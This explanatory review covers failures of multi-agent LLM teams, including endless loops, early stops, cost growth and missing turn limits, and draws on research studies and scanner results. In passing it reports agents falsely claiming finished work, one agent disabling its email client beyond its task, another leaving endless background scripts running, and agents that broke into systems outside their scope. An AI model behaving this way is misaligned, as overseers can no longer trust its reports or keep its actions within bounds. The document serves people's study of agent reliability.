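Benchmarks leave out much of what goes wrong in working software, such as outages and changed interfaces. For *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) filtered about 7,000 GitHub search results and extracted 1,196 separate failures from 467 bug reports and proposed code changes in 229 projects. They added 397 records from research papers and sorted everything into 65 types.

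Li and colleagues then compared their types with MAST's fourteen modes and found that 63% of the GitHub episodes belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. To test this, they judged 50 randomly chosen episodes one by one and concluded that MAST could not express 39 of them (78%), while their comparison of types had given 33 (66%). The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50 episodes (72%), compared with about 59% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.32. The exact figure of 63% is therefore uncertain, though both methods put well over half of the episodes outside MAST.

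Much of the gap comes from failures that agents didn't mainly cause. Li and colleagues classify 47.5% of the GitHub episodes as non-agentic, meaning that outside conditions were the main cause. The largest single type, at 26.3%, is the failure of an external tool or programming interface. MAST describes what agents do wrong, so it has no label for a server that is down. If no non-agentic type has a MAST counterpart, these types make up about three quarters of the 63%, and roughly 15% of all episodes are failures with some agent involvement that MAST doesn't cover.

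Li and colleagues matched every MAST mode to at least one type in their new taxonomy, so it covers stopping failures. They place an agent that keeps retrying a failed tool call without using the error message under *self-regulation*, the ability to monitor and correct its own work. Failures of self-regulation account for 139 GitHub episodes (11.6%) and 50 of the records from papers (12.6%). Loops must make up a smaller share, because the class includes all kinds of poor monitoring and recovery.

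That class probably omits some loops, however, because Li and colleagues sort failures by cause. When an agent sends a correct request to an unavailable service, they classify the failure as external, even if the symptom looks the same. This is sensible for developers, because the repair lies outside the agent, but it makes loops harder to count, since an agent that retried an unavailable service all night might be recorded only as an outage.

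The findings also depend on the search terms Li and colleagues used, including "loop", "timeout" and "crash", which favour failures with a visible symptom. An early stop often leaves a plausible final message and no error, so a developer may never report it or may describe it only as a wrong answer. Li and colleagues warn that their shares reflect what people report in public, not how often failures occur. Still, self-regulation failures are about equally common in both sources, so researchers do not seem to have exaggerated control failures relative to the developers who report bugs. The share of failures in carrying out actions, by contrast, differs by 48 percentage points.

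Li and colleagues published in 2026, but their GitHub searches ended between May and August 2025, so their episodes come from about the same generation of models as MAST's traces. For later evidence, they applied their taxonomy, unchanged, to twelve studies from July 2025 to September 2026. Of the 69 failures in those studies, 68 fitted an existing type, and the exception was "context collapse". This is some evidence that the kinds of failure have changed little, but it does not show whether each kind has become rarer.

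In a much smaller study, *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined failed cases from three open-source systems by hand and found that the mix of failures depended on the system. They classed 17.24% of failures as "round limitation" in AutoGen-Code, which writes programs. The share was 5.26% in RCLAgent, which traces the causes of software faults, and zero in SWE-Agent, which repairs bugs in existing code. The percentages match samples of 29, 19 and 39 cases, so the first two shares would be five cases and one case.

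Zhang and colleagues do not define round limitation, but the name suggests that the run reached a cap on rounds. The cap may have stopped a loop or cut short useful work, and a developer would have to read the traces to know whether to raise the cap or fix the loop. Within each system, the failures fell into only three types, which supports the advice to study the traces of one's own system before relying on general percentages.

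### Agents left running

Agents that run permanently raise a further problem, because completing a task does not end their work. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied six of them for two weeks in a laboratory with real tools. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to messaging services, lasting memory and a computer. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine and could exchange messages with people and other agents on the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers then tried to make the agents fail.

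One of the eleven case studies concerns looping that wasted resources, and Shapira and colleagues list uncontrolled resource consumption among the behaviours they observed. This is strong evidence that the problem exists, since the researchers are named, witnessed the events themselves and have published the full Discord logs. But it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs, because participants were encouraged to break the agents and their methods included deliberate attempts to exhaust resources. Agents that looped under these conditions may not do so in ordinary use.

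OpenClaw also breaks the classic assumption that only a message can wake an idle agent. By default, it sends each agent a "heartbeat" every 30 minutes, telling it to work through a checklist. An agent that finds nothing to do replies with a fixed phrase, which the harness discards. This is better than a team that must fill every turn with text, because an agent can end its turn without prompting a reply from anyone. But the heartbeats continue and the agent can edit its own checklist, so it could add a job that never ends and return to it every half hour.

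Shapira and colleagues rarely saw their agents use this freedom. People started most of the agents' actions, and even when told to act on their own, the agents tended to ask people for detailed instructions. Faulty software partly explains this, since the heartbeats and scheduled tasks often failed to run, but the agents still depended on instructions after an update during the study. When left alone, these agents were more likely to stop and wait than to run endlessly.

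In several cases, the agents also reported success before the work was done, and the state of their computers contradicted the reports. One agent, which had no tool for deleting emails, disabled its whole email client to protect a secret but did not properly check that the secret was gone. An automatic test would catch such an early stop in a benchmark, but here the owner had to rely on the agent's report unless somebody inspected the machine.

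In the 2026 break-ins, AI laboratories' own agents entered other organisations' systems. These were failures of scope, meaning the agents acted outside the area they had permission to work in.

The best-known story of a runaway loop, in which two agents exchanged messages for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000, is harder to assess. Such a bill is possible. If the agents made five calls a minute between them, each with a record of 200,000 tokens, at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, each call would cost 60 cents and eleven days would cost about $47,500. But without a named company, an invoice or a trace, the story is an anecdote, and it is much weaker evidence than the logs that Shapira and colleagues published.

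## Why do agent teams keep running or go round in loops?

A run goes on too long when the agents don't act on the condition that should end it and no hard limit stops it. Sometimes an agent misses or misjudges the condition. In other cases every agent follows its instructions, but the way the team passes messages and work around keeps the run going.

### When an agent does not recognise the end

In the simplest case, an agent never received the stopping condition. Suppose the developer of the web-shop team writes "the task is finished when the reviewer approves" only in the planner's instructions. The reviewer tells the coder, "Approved, the empty date works now." The coder has instructions only to improve the code after each review, so it answers, "Thanks, I have also renamed two columns," and sends a new version. The reviewer has instructions to check every new version, so it starts another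 review. Both agents are following their instructions, and the planner, the only agent that knows the rule, receives no message.

ChatDev has some protection against an agent that lacks the rule for ending a conversation. According to Cemri and colleagues, two agents work on each of its sub-tasks, and either can end the conversation with an agreed phrase.

Even a written stopping condition may not reach the agent that needs it. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a bug report about PraisonAI, an open-source agent framework. One agent handed a task to another, but the framework added the user's message to the chat history only after the model had processed the handoff, so the receiving agent never got it. If the shop owner had written "stop after the filter, I will do the rest" in such a message, the coder would have started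 work without that rule. The study also has a category for settings that one component fails to pass to the next, and a team could lose its hard turn limit in this way.

An agent can also lose a condition it once had. A model can read only a limited amount of text in one call, its *context window*, so in long runs the harness has to shorten the record, either by cutting the oldest messages (truncation) or by having a model replace them with a summary (compaction). According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now routine in long runs, and harnesses trigger it well before the window is full because models work less well with very long records.

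Suppose the shop owner's first message ended with "leave the layout alone and stop when the tests pass". Sixty turns later, the harness replaces the early messages with a summary: "Goal: improve the sales report. Date filter added, tests pass." The coder reads this and replies, "Next I will tidy the layout." Truncation can cause the same problem by deleting the oldest messages, which usually contain the task. *SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling errors in agent workflows, describes how agents in long group discussions lose early instructions and then give repetitive answers. Vinay adds that the model has no way to notice the loss, because it cannot see that any text is missing.

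Lost conversation history accounts for only 2.8% of the labels in the October 2025 version of MAST, which probably understates the problem. The label describes an agent that falls back to an earlier state of the conversation. If a coding agent lost only the stopping rule, an annotator would more likely label the agent as unaware of termination conditions.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, directly measured how shortening an agent's record affects whether it ends a run. They ran the language model MiniMax-M3 as a single agent on AppWorld's simulated services, with a compaction routine adapted from OpenClaw. For each run that had included a compaction, they returned to the final decision, where the run had ended, and sampled the model's next action ten times each with the full record, a summary and a truncated version. At the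 tightest limit, 2,000 tokens, the model ended the run in 44.6% of samples with the summary, 66.6% with the full record and 77.2% with the truncated version.

Surprisingly, a truncated record beat the full one. Truncation keeps the latest actions word for word, which probably makes it obvious that the agent has just completed the last step, while a summary turns the same actions into a description of progress and plans. But agents with truncated records solved fewer tasks overall, 42.2% compared with 72.8% for agents with summaries at the same limit. The test also covered only points where a run had ended, so it didn't measure how often a truncated record would lead an agent to stop too soon.

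Min and colleagues also found that compaction makes agents repeat themselves. At 590 compaction points, they restored the same state of the simulated services and let the agent continue for up to five actions, with either the old record or the summary. With the summary, the first action was blocked or ended in an error more often, with about one extra failure in every nine continuations (0.108 per continuation). Repeated calls rose only slightly at the first action (0.031) and more from the second action on. This suggests that the agents first ran into errors and then redid earlier work to recover what they had known. Min and colleagues call the study preliminary and could not fully separate facts that the summary left out from facts the agent had but didn't use.

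Their results are also relevant to agents that have the condition but carry on anyway. Even with the full record, the model continued in a third of the samples. Some of these extra actions may have been sensible checks, but a vague condition makes it hard to know when to stop checking. For example, a planner might tell the coder to finish "when the report is reliable". The coder says that the tests pass, then adds, "Before we finish, I should handle time zones," and then raises leap years. Because the planner gave no test for "reliable", nothing in the record shows that this extra work is unnecessary.

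A stopping condition can also be impossible to meet. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one recent change, waited about three minutes, declared the files stable and stopped. The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and watch that same file until it stopped changing, so that every check would reset the condition. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it. Both were endless loops that kept running after Ash's turn ended. A cap on model calls would not have stopped them because they made none. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash named wasted resources among the problems but left the scripts running.

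### When replies, handoffs and checks keep a run going

A conversation can continue simply because each message invites a reply. After the reviewer approves the work, the coder might write, "Thank you! Shall I add a month filter too?" The reviewer replies, "Good idea, which format would you use?" The coder answers, and the exchange continues even though nobody asked for a month filter.

Two models can keep such an exchange going without any instruction to do so. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) describes an experiment in which two models responded to each other from a range of opening sentences, with no prompts, system instructions or shared memory. Many conversations became repetitive after some steps, and both models then kept producing similar text. A cap of 50 tokens per reply often cut sentences short and may have affected the pattern. The models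 also had no task to finish. The result makes repetition between working agents more plausible but gives little indication of how common it is.

Shapira and colleagues tried to produce a conversational loop and succeeded with an instruction that made every message require an answer. A researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to respond to each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They were still doing so at least nine days later and had used about 60,000 tokens. During that time they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. At $3 per million tokens, the exchange cost about 18 cents, though the true cost would be higher if the count leaves out the history that the agents reread for each message.

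In an earlier attempt, the researcher had asked Ash only to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code for the supposed copy to compare, but it resolved the confusion and ended the conversation after about six minutes. The idea for these tests came from an exchange that looked endless and alarmed the agents' owner, who shut Flux down. A person had in fact been prompting the agents every few messages. Shapira and colleagues therefore report one long loop, which they caused by instruction, and no case of two agents that kept talking for days unprompted.

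An agent may also decide to stop but be unable to do so. In another of their cases, Ash said "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, then answered the next person who addressed it. Ash had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its own processing, so each new message made it start again.

Tasks can loop between agents just as messages can. *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug*, a blog post on tianpan.co, gives the example of a company with a support agent and a billing agent. A customer complains about being charged for support they never received and also asks to have their access restored. The support agent notices the charge and hands the request to the billing agent, which notices the lost access and hands it back. Both agents are following their instructions, and the company's statistics may look healthy because each handoff is recorded as a successful transfer.

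This post also repeats the untraceable story of the $47,000 bill, so its example shows how a loop can happen but not that loops happen often. But Hou and colleagues cite a 2024 bug report from CrewAI users about agents that loop when a setting allows them to delegate work to each other. Whether the agents could notice the loop depends on what they pass on. If the support agent sends the whole record, the billing agent's reply and the next handoff become part of it, and either agent could see that the request has come back. If it sends only the customer's request, the agents can't tell a repeated handoff from the first.

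A team can also loop because its work keeps failing the same check. Suppose the harness accepts the coder's report only in a strict data format, but the coder begins with a friendly sentence that breaks the format. The harness returns the message "Invalid format, try again." The coder apologises and resends the report with the same friendly sentence. Every rejection is correct, but the loop continues until the model happens to produce a valid report.

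Hou and colleagues found a loop of this kind in LiteRAG, an open-source project. Its planner asks a model for a plan and tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails or a later step rejects the plan, the code calls the model again, with no cap on attempts. The code also discards the parser's error, so the next call can't use it.

Free text can also fail a check repeatedly. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents try to sell a service to a resistant counterpart, and calls this pattern "polite loops". The seller sends a fluent, relevant message, the counterpart rejects it, and the seller repeats the same approach in new words. If the seller's rules forbid the only thing the counterpart wants, such as a discount, no wording will pass the check.

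Hard limits should catch all of these cases, but they can fail if they apply at the wrong level. Suppose the developer limits the coder to ten turns per assignment. When the coder reaches the limit, the planner inspects the result and writes, "Not finished, please continue." This starts a new assignment with another ten turns, and nothing limits the number of assignments. Hou and colleagues describe the general case, in which a turn cap on an inner agent doesn't cover an outer cycle where an evaluator sends the work back.

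A limit works only if it counts something that increases on every pass through the loop. Capping the planner at five assignments would do this and, together with the coder's limit, would allow at most 50 coder turns.

### Looking for missing limits in source code

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, published in July 2026, Hou and colleagues searched real projects for *infinite agentic loops*, which they define as feedback paths that repeatedly trigger costly or state-growing actions without an effective stopping bound. A feedback path is a chain of steps that leads back to its start. For example, a model call requests a tool, and the tool's result goes into the next model call. A state-growing action adds to something that the next pass will reuse, usually the conversation record. Under this definition, a loop that eventually stops still counts as a failure if nothing in the code guarantees that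 it will.

The scanner, IAL-Scan, reads a project's Python code without running it. It first translates the code into a common form, because the eight frameworks it supports express the same behaviour in different ways. In LangGraph, for example, a loop may exist only as an entry in a list of connections between steps, with no loop statement in the project.

The scanner builds a graph from this. Its points are model calls, tool calls, additions to the record, and *controllers*, the parts of the program that decide whether to go round again. Arrows connect each point to those that can follow it. Some arrows represent transitions that the framework makes by itself. The scanner then looks for strongly connected components, which are groups of points where each point can be reached from every other. In the web-shop team, the coder and the reviewer form such a group because work can pass from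 either to the other. The planner's final report to the shop owner is outside the group because nothing leads back from it.

Many of these groups are harmless, such as code that pages through a list of results, and the scanner discards them. For the rest, it determines what controls another pass: a fixed rule, the model's output, a tool's result, an error or some mixture. It then checks whether a limit covers the loop. The limit must constrain the controller or a part of the program that contains the whole loop, and an exit that depends on the model's output does not count.

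Hou and colleagues applied the scanner to 6,549 Python repositories on GitHub. They included only applications with at least one star, which excluded tutorials and the frameworks themselves. The graph analysis found 340 suspicious loops, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then filtered out likely false alarms, leaving 74 reports. Two of the researchers read the code behind each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms were real feedback loops with limits that the scanner had missed, such as a counter outside the body of the loop.

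| Where the limit was missing | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or rejection | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Multi-agent chat (no turn limit) | 14 | 13 |
| Loop in a workflow graph | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation, evaluation or nested runs | 5 | 4 |

The researchers also recorded causes, and one failure could have several. Of the 68 failures, 28 involved retries controlled by a tool's result, 26 left the decision to end to the model, and 23 had no exit at all. Fourteen were multi-agent chats without a turn limit, which a developer can usually fix with one setting. AutoGen projects accounted for 22 of the failures, second only to LangGraph with 23, perhaps partly because AutoGen's rotating team has no turn limit by default.

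The 47 projects are 0.7% of the repositories, but the true share is probably higher. Hou and colleagues compared the scanner with two other detectors based on language models on 264 of the repositories and found seven failures that the scanner had missed. GPT-5.5's filtering also varied between runs, keeping 64 of the 68 confirmed failures in one repetition and 60 in another.

The 68 failures are faults that people found by reading code, without having to observe an endless run. In some of these loops, the model or tool may nearly always behave well enough to end the loop. The study therefore measures how often developers leave out a safeguard, not how often the omission causes damage.

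One of the published examples comes from a virtual assistant that NVIDIA offers developers as a blueprint. In simplified form, its loop works like this:

```
repeat forever:
    reply = call the model with the history
    if reply has no tool request and no usable text:
        add "Respond with a real output." to the history
    else:
        return reply
```

Normally the model returns an answer or a tool request on the first pass, and the loop ends. If the reply is empty, the code adds a short reminder and tries again, which is reasonable once or twice. But something in the history, such as a malformed tool result, may be causing the empty reply. The reminder doesn't remove that cause, so each retry may fail the same way, and the loop ends only when the model returns a usable reply. In the scanner's graph, the model call and the addition to the history form a closed group, the controller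 depends on the model's output, and no limit covers the group.

The function is written as a step for a LangGraph graph. LangGraph's recursion limit counts steps, so it would count the entire loop as one step however many times the code called the model. The limit would cover the outer loop but miss the inner one, the reverse of the earlier mistake with the coder's ten turns. A counter inside the loop that raises an error after the third failed attempt would fix this.

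Hou and colleagues excluded loops that have a proper limit but make no progress. Such loops can't be found by reading code. If the web-shop team has a cap of 100 turns and the coder spends 90 of them rerunning a test that has already passed, the code still meets the scanner's standard.

Finding this sort of waste requires traces of actual runs. In *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, George, Ray and colleagues (2025) examined 1,575 runs of a stock-market assistant they had built in LangGraph, with a supervisor, a search agent and an agent for share prices. They distinguish *productive cycles*, in which repeated calls make progress, from *bad cycles*, in which they don't. For example, calling the same price tool twice can be productive when an agent is comparing two companies, but not when it fetches the same price again.

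George and colleagues found bad cycles in 57 runs, or 3.6%. Some of these runs ended in an error when they reached the recursion limit. In others, which they call *silent cycles*, the agent kept regenerating information it already had and no error appeared. LangGraph's recursion limit was in force, so a missing bound can't explain the waste. The rate comes from one application and excludes runs that only had unnecessary steps, which the researchers classified separately.

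### What a loop costs

Even a loop that eventually stops can be expensive, because a harness normally sends the whole record to the model on every turn. Suppose the record has 2,000 tokens at the start and each turn adds 500. The first turn reads 2,000 tokens, the second 2,500 and the third 3,000. Over *n* turns, the model reads

*T*(*n*) = 2,000*n* + 250*n*(*n* − 1)

tokens. The table gives the totals, with the cost at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens.

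| Turns | Tokens read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42,500 | $0.13 |
| 20 | 135,000 | $0.41 |
| 50 | 712,500 | $2.14 |
| 100 | 2,675,000 | $8.03 |

A team reads 63 times as many tokens in a run of 100 turns as in a run of 10. The second term in the formula grows with the square of the number of turns, so in a long run, doubling the turns nearly quadruples the tokens. If the team finishes its work at turn 10 but stops at turn 20, the extra turns more than triple the input cost. If it continues until a cap of 100 turns, it reads over 98% of its tokens after the work is done.

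A loop that restarts with a fresh record reads fewer tokens per turn. If the planner sends the coder back ten times, and each assignment starts again at 2,000 tokens and lasts ten turns, the coder reads 425,000 tokens in total, about a sixth of what it would read in 100 continuous turns. An outer loop without a limit therefore adds to the bill at a steady rate, without the acceleration that would draw attention to it.

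Many providers also charge less for input that repeats the start of an earlier request. This lowers the price of rereading, but the total number of input tokens still grows with the square of the number of turns.

Shortening the record limits the growth in tokens read per turn. If the harness caps the record at 10,000 tokens, an agent reads at most a million tokens over 100 turns, not counting the tokens used to write the summaries. But in experiments by Min and colleagues, an agent working from a summary was less likely to stop when it reached the end and more likely to repeat earlier calls. Compaction makes each turn cheaper but may add turns, so a developer who uses it to save money should also check whether runs have become longer.

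## Why do agents stop before the work is done?

A run that stops too soon costs less than a loop, and it often ends with a confident message that the work is complete. Usually, an agent or checker with the power to end the run has wrongly judged that the work is done. In other cases, the harness cuts off a run that the agents would have continued.

### When one agent declares the work finished

If a closing phrase ended the web-shop team's run, the coder might write "TERMINATE" as soon as its own tests passed, before the reviewer had opened the change. The shop owner would then get a report that still crashes on an empty date. Cemri and colleagues saw a similar early stop in ChatDev, where the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended its discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the requirements.

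An agent can also wrongly report that its own part is done. In one HyperAgent run, a team was repairing a bug in Flask, a Python toolkit for websites. The editing agent wrote a new version of a function and reported that it had applied the change, but the file still contained the old version. Another agent's test then failed because the function did not accept the new setting. Without that test, the team could have reported a repair it hadn't made. In another HyperAgent run, the testing agent noted that its output was "just an example", but the planner thanked it for running the test and treated the test as passed.

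Some agents stop by handing the task back to the user. In a third HyperAgent run, the agents could not reproduce a bug in matplotlib, a plotting library, so the planner had the editor draft advice for the user, including a suggestion to install a newer version, and then decided to wait for a response. Cemri and colleagues use this run to illustrate step repetition, conversation reset and disobeying a role, not premature termination, so someone counting only runs labeled premature termination could miss it.

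An agent can also submit its result before another agent has answered its question, which *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* calls "filing with a request outstanding". The paper's taxonomy treats this as a form of MAST's premature termination that occurs whether or not the agents share a workspace. Dijkstra and Scholten's receipts would keep the run open while the other agent was still working on its answer.

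### Checks that test only the surface

A checker should catch these mistakes, but it may test only what is easy to test. ChatDev's chess program passed review because it compiled, although it broke the rules of chess. MetaGPT also wrote a chess program, but the code that Cemri and colleagues print works out legal moves only for pawns, with a note to add the other pieces later. The five printed tests for the other pieces each check that the program allows one legal move, such as a knight going from b1 to c3, so a program that accepted every move would pass all five.

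Cemri and colleagues found that many checkers worked this way even when instructed to verify thoroughly, so better instructions may not be enough.

An engineer at Anthropic describes a similar case from 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.5, working alone, built a program for making simple video games. The editing screens opened and the characters appeared, but the game ignored the player's input because the code linking the characters to the game was broken. A checker that only looked at the screen would probably have approved the program, but trying to play the game would have revealed the fault.

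The engineer then added a separate evaluator agent that clicked through the running program as a user would. In early runs, it found real faults, then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work anyway. The engineer found that agents tend to praise their own work, and that even a separate evaluator is generous towards text and code from a language model. After the engineer revised the evaluator's instructions several times, its judgements became reasonable, though it still missed some faults. This is one engineer's account and gives no counts, so it doesn't show how often checkers fail in this way.

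Surface checks are weakest when later results depend on earlier ones. In another project, Anthropic had an agent write a program that models the early universe. A small numerical error at one stage of the program can subtly shift everything after it. The program could run to the end and print plausible but wrong numbers, so the agent needed an existing program to compare them with.

### Agreement that comes too early

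Having several checkers doesn't help much if they influence each other. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The questions came from fields such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming, and the agents used open models of very different sizes. Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round.

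Pitre and colleagues compared the failed debates with 500 successful ones. Agents agreed too early ("premature consensus") in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups (35%). The prompt for labelling the successful debates hid the outcome, but quick agreement on a right answer may still look less premature than quick agreement on a wrong one, which could explain part of the gap.

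The agreement tends to form when agents first see each other's answers. In the second round, individual reasoning errors became less common and consensus errors more common. The majority started with a wrong answer in about 61% of debates, and the group corrected it in only a third of those, or 20.7% of all debates. Debate still helped more often than it hurt, because the group overturned a correct majority in only 3.6% of all debates. But when only a minority had the right answer, the group was more than twice as likely to suppress it (13.5% of debates) as to adopt it (5.8%).

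Premature consensus stops a debate early only if the harness ends it when the agents agree. Pitre and colleagues found that further rounds often preserved the wrong answer, so forcing the agents to continue could delay the stop without correcting the answer. Using the agents' stated confidence as a stopping rule is no safer, because they became more confident even when they were wrong.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports related cases from teams that estimated probabilities for market questions. In one, peer critique eliminated a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in a fixed sequence, and later agents committed to a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. These are single cases, and Pitre and colleagues warn that their debates do not cover long software projects, where agents interact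 mainly through files and tools.

### New sessions and hard limits

Agents can also stop too soon on long projects, because these often don't fit into one context window and the work continues in a new session, with an agent that remembers nothing. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift.

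*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* lists a failure in which a later session sees the existing progress and declares the whole project finished. Suppose the shop owner asked for a date filter, a month filter and a button to export the report. The third session finds both filters and a set of passing tests. Nothing in the code shows that the export button is missing, so the project looks complete unless the agent can compare the code with the original request. Agents also often mark a feature as complete without testing it from start to finish, which gives the next session a false record.

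An agent can also fail by trying to build everything at once, because it can run out of context in the middle of a feature and leave undocumented, broken code.

Some models wrap up early as they approach what they take to be their context limit. Anthropic's engineers call this "context anxiety", though the term describes only behaviour. They saw it strongly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Compaction did not solve the problem because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. The engineers instead started a fresh agent with written notes. The behaviour had largely disappeared in Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this example to argue that developers should keep questioning a harness's assumptions about what a model can't do, because those assumptions go out of date as models improve.

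A hard limit can end a run that the agents would have continued. If the web-shop team needs 25 turns and the limit is 20, the run stops early however good its checker is. This kind of stop is easier to detect because the trace usually breaks off mid-step and the harness can record that it reached the limit. It becomes harder to detect if the harness asks a model to turn the unfinished work into a polished final answer.

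### A small model of early and late stops

A simple calculation shows how a rule that prevents early stops can cause late ones. Suppose a checker examines the work after every round. It marks unfinished work as done with probability *a* and finished work as unfinished with probability *b*. Assume for now that its verdicts are independent.

A run gets through one unfinished round without stopping with probability 1 − *a*, and through *n* of them with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ. The chance of an early stop is therefore

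*P*(early) = 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

If *a* is 5% and the task has ten unfinished rounds, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, because the checker has ten chances to make the mistake. Over 50 unfinished rounds, the chance of an early stop is 92%.

After completion, the run continues for at least one extra round with probability *b*, for at least two with probability *b*², and so on. The average number of extra rounds is the sum of these probabilities:

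*b* + *b*² + *b*³ + … = *b* / (1 − *b*)

If *b* is 30%, a run that reaches completion continues for 0.43 extra rounds on average.

If two independent checkers must both say "done", they both wrongly say so in 0.05², or 0.25%, of unfinished rounds, and the chance of an early stop over ten rounds falls to 2.5%. But once the work is complete, they both recognise it in only 0.7², or 49%, of rounds, so the average overrun rises to 0.51/0.49, or 1.04 rounds.

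If either checker can end the run alone, early stops rise instead, to 64%, because at least one checker wrongly says "done" in 9.75% of unfinished rounds. Letting any agent write the closing phrase causes the same problem, since each additional agent is another source of false endings.

| Rule for ending the run | Stops early | Stops late | Stops on time | Average overrun after completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
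| One checker | 40.1% | 18.0% | 41.9% | 0.43 rounds |
| Either of two checkers | 64.2% | 3.2% | 32.6% | 0.10 rounds |
| Both of two independent checkers | 2.5% | 49.7% | 47.8% | 1.04 rounds |
| Both of two checkers that share half their verdicts | 23.4% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 0.68 rounds |

Requiring two independent checkers to agree raises the share of runs that stop on time only from 42% to 48%. The requirement mainly replaces early stops with late ones, which is usually better because a late stop in this model wastes only a round or two. Ignoring the extra computation for the second checker, the stricter rule is better whenever an early stop does more harm than about two wasted rounds.

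### Why two copies of one model are not two independent checkers

A developer who wants a second checker often calls the same model again. Both copies have the same training, and they usually read the same record and follow similar instructions. If the first doesn't test an illegal chess move, the second probably won't either. Pitre and colleagues found that teams built from one model had more failures of correction than mixed teams, and they suggest that such agents "share blind spots". Still, mixing models may not solve the problem, because premature consensus did not change significantly with team size, roles or choice of model.

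The last row of the table shows what sharing does to the gain. Suppose that in a share *s* of rounds the second checker gives the same verdict as the first, and in the rest it judges independently. Both wrongly say "done" with probability

*sa* + (1 − *s*)*a*²

If *s* is one half and *a* is 5%, this is 2.6%, about ten times the rate for independent checkers. Early stops fall from 40% to only 23%, and if *s* is 1, the second checker has no effect. The overrun is smaller than for independent checkers, because checkers that often agree also tend to recognise at the same time that the work is done.

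The half is only an illustration, but if the checkers share just 10% of their verdicts, early stops still rise from 2.5% to 7%. Two independent false claims in the same round are so rare that even a few shared ones outnumber them.

Adding more copies doesn't solve this. If all the copies give the same verdict in half the rounds, they will all be wrong together in at least 2.5% of unfinished rounds. The chance of an early stop over ten rounds then can't fall below 22%, while each added copy raises the average overrun towards 1.86 rounds.

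The model's other assumption, that a checker's verdicts are independent between rounds, is also doubtful. A checker that tests only whether the program compiles will approve the first version that compiles. A critic that miscounts the syllables in a line may reject the same correct poem every time. If *b* is 30% because the checker never recognises completion on three tasks in ten, the average overrun of 0.43 rounds is misleading. Seven tasks stop on time, and three continue until a hard limit ends them, or indefinitely if there is none.

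### How one team makes both errors

With a fixed checker, a stricter stopping rule causes fewer early stops but more late ones, while a worse checker causes more of both. If *a* rises to 10% and *b* to 50%, a single checker stops early in 65% of runs over ten unfinished rounds. In the rest, it continues for one extra round on average.

Cemri and colleagues' counts for two open models show both patterns. Each row covers 100 traces, labelled by o1.

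| Framework and model | Unaware of termination conditions | Premature termination |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev with Qwen | 94 | 1 |
| MetaGPT with Qwen | 3 | 47 |
| ChatDev with CodeLlama | 97 | 25 |
| MetaGPT with CodeLlama | 76 | 26 |

On the same tasks with Qwen, ChatDev almost always ran too long and MetaGPT often stopped early. MetaGPT's fixed order of work may leave fewer places for a conversation to drag on, but the study didn't test this. With CodeLlama, the weaker model, both frameworks often made both errors. For ChatDev with CodeLlama, the two error counts add up to 122 across 100 traces, so at least 22 traces have both labels.

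The model above can't produce such a trace, because each of its runs ends only once. A ChatDev run has several sub-tasks, each with its own conversation and its own ending. The agents can argue over the design long after settling it, then approve the code without testing it. If a run has four such conversations, each with a single checker, ten unfinished rounds and the original error rates, about 45% of runs will contain at least one early stop and one late one.

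## Which remedies make agents stop at the right time?

Cemri and colleagues tested repairs on two teams in their study, ChatDev and the AG2 mathematics team. They rewrote each team's instructions and also tried a new structure that changed which agent could end the run.

### Changing who may end the run

In ChatDev, the new instructions let only the superior in each pair end a conversation, so the product officer could no longer end talks with the chief executive too soon. ChatDev then solved 11 of 32 programming tasks (34.4%), up from 8 (25.0%). The researchers had also rewritten the tester's role, so the gain can't be credited to the closing rule alone.

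The structural change let work go back after a bad review, whereas the original ChatDev moved through its phases in a fixed order. The run ended only when it reached an iteration cap or when the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the team had dealt with every review. This version solved 13 tasks (40.6%).

These numbers are small enough that chance could explain the improvement. In the most favourable case, the restructured team solved the same eight tasks as the original and five more. If the change had made no difference, either version would have been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those five tasks, and the same version would have solved all five about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, success rose only from 89.6% to 91.5%, or about three problems.

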